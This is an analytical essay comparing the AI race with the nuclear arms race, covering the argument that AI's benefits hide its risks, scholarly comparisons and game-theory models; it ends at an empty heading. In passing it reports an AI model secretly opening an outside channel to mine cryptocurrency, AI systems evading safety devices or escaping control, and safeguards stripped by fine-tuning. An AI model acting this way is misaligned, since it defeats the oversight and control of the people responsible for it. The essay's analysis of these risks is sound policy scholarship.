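# AI Races and Nuclear Arms Races: How Far the Comparison Holds, and Whether AI's Benefits Hide Its Risks

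## The comparison and the argument about AI's benefits

The AI race is the competition among companies and among states, chiefly the United States and China, to be the first to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians, researchers and journalists often compare it to the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts have compared AI to at least fifty other things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has prevailed.

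American officials use the comparison to urge speed. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to acquire advanced AI, like the wartime Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want more control over AI draw on the same history, and some propose an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

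One version of the comparison is the bright-side argument that nobody gains from a nuclear war, whereas AI brings real benefits, which may obscure its dangers and weaken restraint. The people who make this argument do not all mean the same thing by it.

### The nuclear arms race

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other because each fears falling behind. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. The cause is often a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival takes similar steps.

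Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more that August, and had a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. During those four years, the great powers discussed avoiding a race altogether. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international organization control of fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reports one explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, which is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

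Both countries went on to build hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, until each could destroy the other even after being struck first. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Neither side could gain by attacking, and both had a reason to bargain. In 1963 they agreed, with Britain, to test nuclear weapons only underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons committed not to acquire them. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The superpowers then agreed to cap missile numbers in 1972, to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and to cut their long-range arsenals in 1991.

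The nuclear arms race has not ended. The last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, partly with "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars.

### The AI race in late 2026

The AI race came to public attention in the fall of 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It gained a million users within days and 100 million within months (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). OpenAI now competes in frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, with American firms such as Anthropic and Google and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

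Private companies develop most AI models. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. In late 2025 Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together planned to raise their capital spending from $360 billion in that fiscal year to $420 billion in the next, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). The two leading states, the United States and China, matter because they control more than two-thirds of the world's compute, the specialized chips and data centers that developers use to train and run models.

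No treaty limits frontier AI, and some of the competitors are aiming at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence to the birth of nuclear weapons. The gravest fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them.

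It is doubtful that all this amounts to an arms race. Most of the scholars whom Hatz reviewed accept the term for military AI but not for the competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. AI is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, or both helpful and harmful ones. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists synthesize new drugs but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Nuclear technology is dual-use as well, since a chain reaction can generate electricity or destroy a city.

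### Versions of the bright-side argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the dangers of AI are harder to picture than those of nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay about his 2024 book *Nexus*, he wrote that people found nuclear risks easy to understand because there was one major threat, nuclear war, and everyone could imagine it. AI, he wrote, creates hundreds of threatening scenarios, including new types of financial crisis, religious cults led by AI and totalitarian empires managed by AI, and many of these scenarios are hard to imagine. He thinks there are so many because AI is an agent and not a tool. In an interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he said that people who invent an atom bomb still decide which cities to bomb, whereas an AI starts to make such decisions itself.

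Harari says that AI has "immense positive potential", but in his account the danger is hard to see because the scenarios are so strange and numerous, not because of that potential. A useless AI that produced hundreds of strange dangers would pose the same difficulty. His argument is related to the argument that AI's benefits hide its risks, but evidence for one need not support the other.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, comes closer. On the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026, he said that AI combines a "positive infinity" of benefit with a "negative infinity" of risk. Most people, he said, know AI as a blinking cursor that explains why the washing machine is broken. It feels beneficial 99% of the time, so when they hear a warning that AI could go rogue, they don't see how the cursor could do that.

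A month later, he called AI "the ultimate devil's bargain" in a conversation with the writer Sam Harris (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026) and described the mechanism more exactly. He asked listeners to think of neighbors whose small business now runs better with a team of AI agents. Then he recalled a model at Alibaba that, while still in training, had opened a secret channel to the outside and begun to mine cryptocurrency. He argued that people see either the benefits or the risks but never hold both in mind at once. Psychologists can test this claim about attention.

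Harris also makes an argument about value. The upsides of AI do not prevent the downsides, but the downsides can destroy the upsides. A cancer drug cannot stop an engineered pathogen that wipes out humanity, whereas the pathogen makes the cancer drug irrelevant. Economic growth of 15% a year is worth little if the same AI yields cyberweapons that bring down the financial system. A line of algebra makes the structure plain. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe that ends everything, *B* the value of AI's benefits if there is no catastrophe, and *L* the loss if there is one. The expected value of going ahead is

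(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

A larger *B* leaves *p* where it was. A larger *p* shrinks the expected benefit and adds to the expected loss. (The two infinities cannot be literal, because an infinite gain minus an infinite loss has no defined value.)

The asymmetry holds for catastrophes that nobody survives, but it is weaker for harms such as lost jobs, which leave a society able to enjoy its new medicines. It also assumes that benefits never reduce risks, and some might. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that people will use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent later problems, in which case *p* would depend partly on how good the technology gets. The asymmetry also concerns what is at stake rather than what people notice, so someone could accept it and still see both the benefits and the risks clearly.

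In an older version of the argument, AI's benefits might mislead people about its risks. In a podcast interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, asked listeners to imagine nuclear weapons that anyone could make from laundry detergent (Yudkowsky 2023, *Full Transcript*). The weapons "spit out gold" until they reach a certain size, then ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate that size. Each increase in size below the threshold is therefore profitable, and the gold gives no hint of where the threshold lies. Yudkowsky put much of the blame on the missing calculation. He said humanity might survive despite the gold if every scientist calculated the same threshold and told politicians.

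Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, said in a June 2025 interview that people will not stop AI because it is "too good for too many things" (transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI*, 2025). He said that the atomic bomb was "really only good for one thing" and that its danger was obvious even without the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI, he said, will be magnificent in healthcare and education and useful to almost any industry that has data.

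Nobody in that last step is deceived about the risk. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe people out at 10 to 20%, which he describes as a gut figure. Yet when Bloomberg TV asked him in November 2025 whether he would stop AI development if he could, he said that he did not know, because AI is "not like nuclear weapons, which are only good for bad things", as NDTV reported. He saw the risk, but the benefits made the choice hard. In the June interview he said that states will also not stop because AI is good for "battle robots", and he pointed out that Europe's AI rules exempt military uses. That reason applies to nuclear weapons too, since their military value drove the earlier race.

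Amodei takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on January 26. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very difficult to restrain it at all. He means money, "literally trillions of dollars per year", and he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even export controls on chips and modest regulation. His testimony deserves some skepticism because he runs one of the leading competitors and also argues that stopping or substantially slowing the technology is untenable, a conclusion that suits his company. But he is describing an obstacle to rules that would also bind Anthropic.

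### Four claims that evidence can test

Taken apart, the bright-side argument consists of four claims:

1. Nobody wants nuclear war, and everybody knows it.
2. AI's benefits are real, and people feel them daily.
3. Felt benefits lower the attention that people pay to AI's risks.
4. Restraint is therefore harder to agree on for AI than for nuclear weapons.

The claim that everybody dreaded nuclear war, and knew that everybody else did, can be tested against historical evidence of what leaders planned for, what they did in crises and what the public believed. Harris himself qualifies the claim. He says people knew what the bomb could do but avoided facing it until films such as *The Day After* (1983) made them. The "more usable" weapons that Kimball describes also count against the claim, since a government that wants them can presumably imagine choosing a limited nuclear war over defeat. Even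 where people did share a dread of war, it did not stop governments from building nuclear weapons for four decades.

The evidence for the claim about AI's benefits consists of figures on use, measured results in medicine and at work, and a comparison with what nuclear technology offered ordinary people. The claim is about felt benefits, such as help with a washing machine, while a cure for cancer or growth of 15% a year is still a promise. Nuclear power had its promises too, which President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program advertised. But Gibbons, drawing on two other analysts, points out that it never involved anything like the release of a powerful general tool to the public. Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, objected to Harris that the "positive infinity" of benefits would go to a tiny fraction of humanity.

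The claim that benefits lower attention to risk is central to the argument and the easiest part to get wrong. The affect heuristic, a pattern known to psychologists, would explain it. People judge a thing's risks and benefits by whether they like it, so those who see high benefits tend to see low risks. Researchers can test the claim by varying what people believe about AI's benefits and measuring how they rate its risks. They can also use surveys to compare people who use AI with people who avoid it.

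There are already reasons for caution about the claim that AI's benefits hide its risks. Hagens told Harris that ten or twelve people he had recently talked to were hostile to AI, yet all used it quite a bit. Harris saw no contradiction, because a tool can help someone privately while it harms the society around them. So few people prove little, but they do show that someone can use AI and still be alarmed by it. Amodei remarks in a footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI's risks. If he is right, any blindness to those risks is concentrated among the people with power over the technology. Harris has another explanation for them, that people rarely question what their salary depends on, and a survey of the general public could not settle whether that is the cause.

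Evidence on the difficulty of restraint comes from formal models of races, the conduct of companies and governments, and the record of arms control. Whether AI's benefits cause that difficulty needs a separate test, because restraint can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with benefits. In May 2023 Hinton said he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research because the Chinese would not stop if Americans did, and "it's very hard to verify whether people are doing it". This is a security dilemma made worse by weak verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It would trouble negotiators even if AI were useless outside war. Harris suggests another reason, that a developer might rather end the world himself than be beaten.

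Hinton's and Amodei's accounts also show that benefits can weaken restraint without hiding the risks. Evidence that experiencing AI's benefits doesn't change people's sense of risk would refute Harris's account of attention, but not the "glittering prize" explanation. These two explanations call for different remedies. Warnings, tests and vivid demonstrations should help if people overlook the danger. But if they see it and want the prize anyway, information will do much less, and agreements will have to change what each party gains by going ahead.

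### Comparing an outcome with a technology

The argument, as usually worded, is flawed because it compares AI, with everything good and bad that may come of it, to nuclear war, which is only the worst outcome of nuclear technology. Almost any technology would look attractive in such a comparison.

| | Worst outcome | Technology as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Nuclear war | Weapons, power stations, medical uses |
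| AI | Loss of control, or a catastrophe that people cause with AI | Medicine, education, software, weapons |

Hinton has compared the outcomes of nuclear war and an AI takeover, and he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. "If there's a nuclear war, we all lose," he told CNN in May 2023, "and it's the same with these things taking over." He reasoned that the United States and China should therefore be able to agree on preventing a takeover. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* reports this alongside his doubts about a pause. The two positions are consistent because rivals can share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe and still fail to agree on halting the technology that might lead to it. Harari also compared outcomes in 2019, when he told an interviewer that humanity would lose an AI arms race no matter who won it (Euronews, 2019).

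When one catastrophe is compared with another, the difference in benefits disappears, because an AI catastrophe has no benefits either. Harari's difference remains, that nuclear war is easier to picture, but it depends on which nuclear outcome one picks. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's center for international security, holds that the threats from AI are more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the global cooling that soot from burning cities could cause. Its harm is slower and less direct than the blast, and harder to imagine.

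In 2019 Bill Gates described both AI and nuclear technology as "promising and dangerous". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* quotes the remark in order to reject the analogy. On this comparison, which covers nuclear power as well as weapons, both technologies have benefits, but they differ in how many they bring, how widely those benefits spread and how soon they arrive. The comparison also makes nuclear power a useful test of whether a technology's benefits hide its risks, since people had decades to be dazzled by its promise or frightened by its dangers.

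Hinton's later remarks fit neither comparison, because he compares nuclear weapons, only one part of nuclear technology, with all of AI. Even for weapons, "only good for bad things" is disputable, because governments that keep them believe they deter attack. Nuclear weapons may therefore have had a benefit too, and a government that values deterrence may overlook the chance of an accident or a miscalculation.

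Defenders of the argument have a good reply to this. Governments and companies choose whether to take the next step, never between catastrophe and safety, so the fair comparison is between one more warhead and one more model. Like a warhead, a new model offers its owner security and perhaps prestige, but it also offers revenue, new medicines and a tool that voters already use at work. On that reading, the argument is about what a government or company gives up by stopping at each step, and a negotiator who asks a rival to forgo the next model is asking for more than one who asks it to forgo the next warhead.

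## How AI and nuclear weapons are alike and how they differ

If the fair comparison is between one more warhead and one more model, it matters who can build each, who owns it and whether a rival can see it. Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology on such points since about 2015, and Hatz's review gathers much of their work.

She searched academic databases, preprints and the open web for English-language works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. Those rules suit a review of lessons, but they favor writers who already thought nuclear history worth studying, so the 43 works don't show how widely the comparison is accepted.

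Studies that compare AI with nuclear technology also differ in what they compare it with. Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. The second is strategy between rival powers, and the third is treaties and international bodies, including proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The fourth is safety rules within one country, where studies often compare AI with nuclear power stations rather than bombs. Wasil and colleagues, for example, want developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as modern nuclear safety rules require.

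These scholars list broad similarities between AI and nuclear technology. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. The differences are more specific. AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and the world does not agree about its dangers as it did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

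Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can be useful despite these differences. It supplies a vocabulary, as when Hendrycks and colleagues turned MAD into mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. It also supplies warnings. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind to leave time for it. The analogy also widens the range of options people will discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of atomic energy, which makes an equally bold plan for AI at least respectable.

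This defense is sensible but limited. People can learn about secrecy from nuclear espionage whatever AI turns out to be. But an official who calls for an AI Manhattan Project is predicting that a similar program would have similar results, and that prediction depends on the two technologies being alike, at least in whatever made the original program work.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, uses nuclear arms control as its main analogy partly because people in AI already share intuitions about deterrence, though it grants that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly. Shared intuitions make an argument quicker to follow, but they would do so even if the analogy were misleading.

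### The main features side by side

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | What it implies for a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Deterrence and war | Uses across the whole economy | Stopping costs more |
| Key input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Chips, data and methods | Controls on supply leak more |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | A finished model is a file | Leads are short |
| Ownership | States | Mostly companies | Rivalry within countries as well as between them |
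| Detection | A test leaves radioactive traces | No known equivalent | Rivals act on guesses |
| Speed of change | New weapons take years | New models take months | Agreements go out of date |
| Acting by itself | No | Increasingly | The winner may not control the prize |
| Proof of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No single event so far | Less shared fear to bargain from |

### Uses and inputs

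Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argued against the analogy in their June 2025 article for AI Frontiers. They argue that the most important application of nuclear technology in world politics is the weapon, and that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. By contrast, they expect AI's most common uses to be commercial applications and military tasks such as supporting decisions. They conclude that AI is not a weapon, and that the nuclear comparison draws attention away from what AI could do for prosperity.

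AI's wide range of uses is a good reason not to copy nuclear rules. It is a weaker reason to reject the comparison between the two races, because a technology with many uses gives rivals more reasons to race. The scholarship on this point supports only the bright-side argument's claim about the size of the prize. We can't infer from the range of AI's uses whether people overlook its dangers.

A technology with many uses also makes a rival's intentions harder to read. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear programs have a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The line is less sharp than they suggest, since France extracts plutonium for civilian reactors, but US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries rely on it. AI has no such line, so a government that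 sees a rival build a data center cannot tell from the building whether it will be used for drug research or war planning. Even a purely commercial boom could therefore set off a security dilemma.

Kahn and Horowitz also object that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its holders can keep from others. They acknowledge that chips come close. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms can get more out of the chips a developer already has.

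Like advanced chips, plutonium and enriched uranium have to be manufactured. Klyman and Piliero point out that few states had the industrial capacity to enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel, and few now have enough advanced chips to build leading models. In both cases the bottleneck is largely a set of factories. Mauricio Baker, one of the scholars Hatz reviews, thinks verifying chips could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments prepare the methods in time.

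Even so, chips are a poorer measure of danger than plutonium. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, makes this point in a paper from the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Inspectors can use physics to say, mostly in advance, how much uranium or plutonium is significant. Nobody can draw a comparable line for compute, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training.

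### Copying and the value of a lead

A thief needs only computers to run a stolen trained model, but would still need plutonium to build a bomb from a stolen design. Stealing a model is also often unnecessary. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero observed that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data.

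Copying has two opposite effects on a race. It makes a pause more dangerous for the leader, since followers will use the time to catch up, but it also makes the lead less valuable, since everyone will soon have much of what the leader builds. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that dangerous abilities will spread and recommends making good use of the time before they do, which she calls an adaptation buffer. On her view, a lead is valuable mainly because it gives society time to prepare.

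How much a lead matters also depends on whether AI's strategic value is "binary" or "continuous", in Kahn and Horowitz's terms. The value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even an old and crude one transforms a state's position. AI's value is continuous, rising with performance as it does for engines or aircraft carriers. If that is right, second place in the AI race is tolerable, but the race has no natural end, because a better model will continue to benefit its owner. Another thousand warheads, by contrast, added little once each superpower could destroy the other.

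Kahn and Horowitz concede that superintelligence might be binary after all, if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but they set the possibility aside as ambiguous and unproven. It deserves more weight than they give it, because some of the leading competitors are aiming at superintelligence. A government that suspects its rival will get there first can start racing without proof that the winner would gain a lasting advantage.

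### Companies, presidents and public release

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion. Companies' current investment in AI data centers exceeds $400 billion. In February 2026 the federation brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. Several objected to Washington's habit of treating the Manhattan Project as the model for AI. They argued that the American government cannot manage AI systems through central control and secrecy because it is not their main builder.

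Gibbons also thinks analysts have examined the analogy's Manhattan Project framing too little. She wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a program dedicated to racing would leave it less time.

Supporters of the framing can answer that private ownership could change. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman notes that Abraham Lincoln nationalized the telegraph network during the Civil War, and that the Defense Production Act of 1950 could let the US government compel AI companies to support the military in a war with China. This shows that a state-run AI program is possible, but not that it would be safer, and the Manhattan Project was itself a race against a feared German bomb.

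As long as companies own the technology, they will compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals, even if two governments agree to a truce. Rehman adds that negotiation is harder now because Cold War agreements relied on detailed knowledge of each side's arsenal, and a government today may not know what its own companies have built. But a government can regulate its companies, and participants at the federation's meeting pointed to existing corporate and tort law. American courts had no such power over Soviet missiles. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) regard governing AI at home as harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

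Gibbons thinks the comparison helps in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and she argues that the heads of AI companies are also single individuals whose decisions could eventually harm millions of people. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this power, according to polls.

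The parallel fails in one way that matters for a race, because AI executives have great power to do harm but much less power to prevent it. A president who decides against a first strike prevents that strike, but a chief executive who decides against releasing a model stops only his own company, and a competitor may release something similar a few months later. Requiring a second signature inside each company would help against a reckless executive but would do little about the competitive pressure on careful ones.

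The harm from a released model also comes indirectly, through whoever uses it. Two analysts Gibbons draws on, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, saw "no comparable analog" to public release for nuclear weapons. The nearest candidate is the publication of scientific knowledge. Before the war, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best, according to Katja Grace's study in Hatz's review. But a reader of physics journals still had to build an industry before he could build a bomb, whereas a person who downloads a model has the capability itself. The better reply to the analysts is that "release" covers two different acts. A company can later restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot get back copies that people have downloaded, so the *Foreign Affairs* objection applies fully only to downloads.

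### Detection and speed

In the late summer of 1949, American and British aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Rehman says some senior Americans still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their nuclear monopoly was over. Panda adds that President Truman seems to have doubted it well after 1949.

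A superintelligent system would leave no such traces in the air. Rehman expects that neither side would know exactly when the other had crossed the threshold, and that even the system's makers might recognize only gradually what they had built. He cites the surprise in the United States when the Chinese company DeepSeek built strong models cheaply. A government that cannot see a rival's progress may assume the worst and speed up. Good detection would not necessarily stop a race, however, since the United States found out about the Soviet bomb and both countries still went on to build hydrogen bombs.

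AI may also change faster than weapons ever did. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a world in which a century's worth of military science happens every decade, though it does not predict whether or when this will happen. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. At that pace, before the last submarine first deployed, military science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of its service. This matters because submarines that an enemy cannot find guarantee retaliation, and so support MAD.

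The faster a technology changes, the sooner any agreement to limit a race in it goes out of date. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that treaties may be too slow for AI and that its rules will have to work at "software speed". But early nuclear technology also developed quickly. Within twenty years of Hiroshima, the superpowers had megaton-range bombs on intercontinental missiles. The treaties that capped missile numbers came later, when both sides had a clearer idea of what they were capping.

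### Who controls the winner's prize

According to Rehman, nuclear security is about controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety is also about controlling the system itself, which might outwit its makers. Even the doomsday device people feared during the Cold War was a crude object with no will of its own, and Rehman sees no nuclear equivalent to alignment, the problem of keeping an AI's aims compatible with those of the people it is meant to serve.

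Klyman and Piliero describe a proposal modeled on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for an AI equivalent, a safety device that a country would want its competitors to have too. The reasoning is sound, but a capable AI system, unlike a warhead, might try to get around its safety device.

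The risk of losing control of AI can slow a race or speed it up, depending on whose mistakes competitors fear. Competitors who think they are likely to lose control themselves have a reason to stop, because they would gain no more by winning than by losing. But one who trusts his own engineers and distrusts his rival's has an extra reason to hurry, because he believes the world will be safer if he wins.

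The contrast between people and machines has limits, because even a perfectly obedient AI would leave in place the human problems that made the Cuban Missile Crisis dangerous. Panda points out that the danger came less from the bomb itself than from misperception, poor communication and badly run organizations.

### One explosion or many slow harms

On the night of March 9, 1945, more than 300 American bombers burned Tokyo and killed over 100,000 people. That August, a single bomber destroyed Hiroshima. Panda compares the two attacks to show that one device in one aircraft could now cause destruction on this scale. People didn't need training in physics to understand what this meant. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

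Panda suspects that AI will have no "Hiroshima moment", a single event that shows everyone what has changed. It may instead spread through armies and economies over years, as electricity and aviation did. Governments would then have to agree on restraint without having all witnessed the same catastrophe.

Every government, though, learned from Hiroshima both how dangerous the bomb was and how useful it was. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control within a year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Governments might draw the same two lessons from an AI disaster, particularly if it revealed a capability that other states then wanted.

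CISAC's article questions whether sudden catastrophe is the right thing to fear. It responds to a one-sentence statement from 2023 in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The article prefers nuclear winter as the comparison because AI is already causing gradual, interconnected damage, such as disinformation, political polarization and fake media that erode people's shared sense of reality. It warns that treating AI as an all-or-nothing threat could bring back the kind of thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

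If CISAC is right, one part of the bright-side argument becomes more plausible, because slow harms reach people through the same products as the benefits and involve no single, visible disaster. But gradual harm today does not rule out a catastrophe later. Makrehchi thinks familiar tools such as audits and liability will work for governing AI's ordinary effects but may not work for its extreme risks. CISAC's comparison with nuclear winter suits the ordinary effects, while nuclear war is the better comparison for the extreme risks. Nuclear winter would also begin with a nuclear war, so even that slow disaster would start suddenly.

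### When a difference matters

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, but counting the entries doesn't show how alike the two are. They list arms races as a similarity, although most of the scholars Hatz reviewed reject that label for AI competition as a whole. They also count the need for scarce hardware as a similarity, while Kahn and Horowitz see AI chips as a point of difference. Both descriptions are defensible because whether two things are alike depends on the level of detail at which they are compared.

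A difference between AI and nuclear weapons matters to an argument when it breaks the mechanism the argument relies on. A security dilemma requires rivals who fear each other and cannot be sure what the other is doing. It works the same way for plutonium and software, so the fact that AI can be copied does not refute it. An export cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the restricted input elsewhere, so the ease with which chips and models leak is a serious objection. Someone who wants to spread AI's benefits may prefer a different precedent. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral proposes the Human Genome Project and calls the nuclear analogy counterproductive.

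Three features of AI matter for the bright-side argument, namely its many uses, the revenue companies earn from it and the absence of an event like Hiroshima. All three should make restraint harder than it was for nuclear weapons. But AI is also easy to copy and hard to detect, which should make restraint harder too. We cannot use history to separate the effect of these factors from that of the benefits, because there has been only one nuclear arms race between superpowers. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about reasoning from a single case, and Ord's warning that history does not directly show what would otherwise have happened.

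## What formal models of races predict

A modeler can change the size of the prize in a race while keeping everything else the same. This is roughly like rerunning the nuclear arms race with a weapon that also cures diseases, which is impossible in reality. The results depend on the modeler's assumptions, and they show what rational rivals would do, which may not be what real governments and companies do.

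### Three simple games

The simplest model of an arms race has two players, each of whom either races or holds back. The table ranks the four outcomes for one player, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in the three games theorists use most.

| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
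| It holds back, its rival races | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A crash, which corresponds to both sides racing, is the worst outcome, so a player who is sure that its rival will race does better to hold back. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

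People who want America to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement around superintelligence would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lay out this reasoning as a payoff table and reject it. They think racers overestimate the prize and make their opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the situation a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

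*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, argues that building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma and using them is a stag hunt. In its example, a country loses 1 by building an arsenal and takes 2 from its rival if it alone builds. Each country does better by building whatever the other does, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't build and −1 instead of −2 if the other does. Both therefore build and end up at −1, although both would get 0 if neither built. When deciding whether to use the weapons, a country prefers peace if it expects peace, because it would lose 2 through retaliation if it struck a peaceful rival. If it expects an attack, it prefers to strike too, because it then loses 4 instead of 5.

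The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who says that AI has no second stage of this kind. He argues that a country can build a bomb without using it, but that on safety advocates' own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post replies that the threshold depends on how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

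### The racer who would rather have built it

Tristan Harris thinks the payoffs in an AI race differ from those in a nuclear one. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that everybody loses in a nuclear war and each side knows that the other knows it, so even enemies who have never spoken can trust each other to want to avoid one. Harris says an AI developer may not share that wish, because a developer who believes that somebody will build a dangerous system anyway can feel blameless for building it first. The developer may even take some comfort in causing the catastrophe, since the AI that replaces humanity would speak his language and carry his logo.

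Harris's evidence for this is thin. He recalls Elon Musk deciding that he would rather be around to see AI arrive than not, but wanting to witness something is different from wanting to have caused it. Harris also thinks that developers have subconsciously accepted the end of the world, which is hard to check. And he compares using nuclear weapons with building AI, which sets an outcome against a technology, as the usual argument about AI's bright side also does.

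If Harris is right about even a few developers, their motive matters most when the danger is greatest. Most formal models treat a catastrophe as equally bad whoever causes it, so a player who is certain the race will end in catastrophe gains nothing by joining. The developers Harris describes would join anyway. This has little to do with the argument that AI's benefits hide its risks, because these developers see the danger clearly.

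### An illustration with numbers

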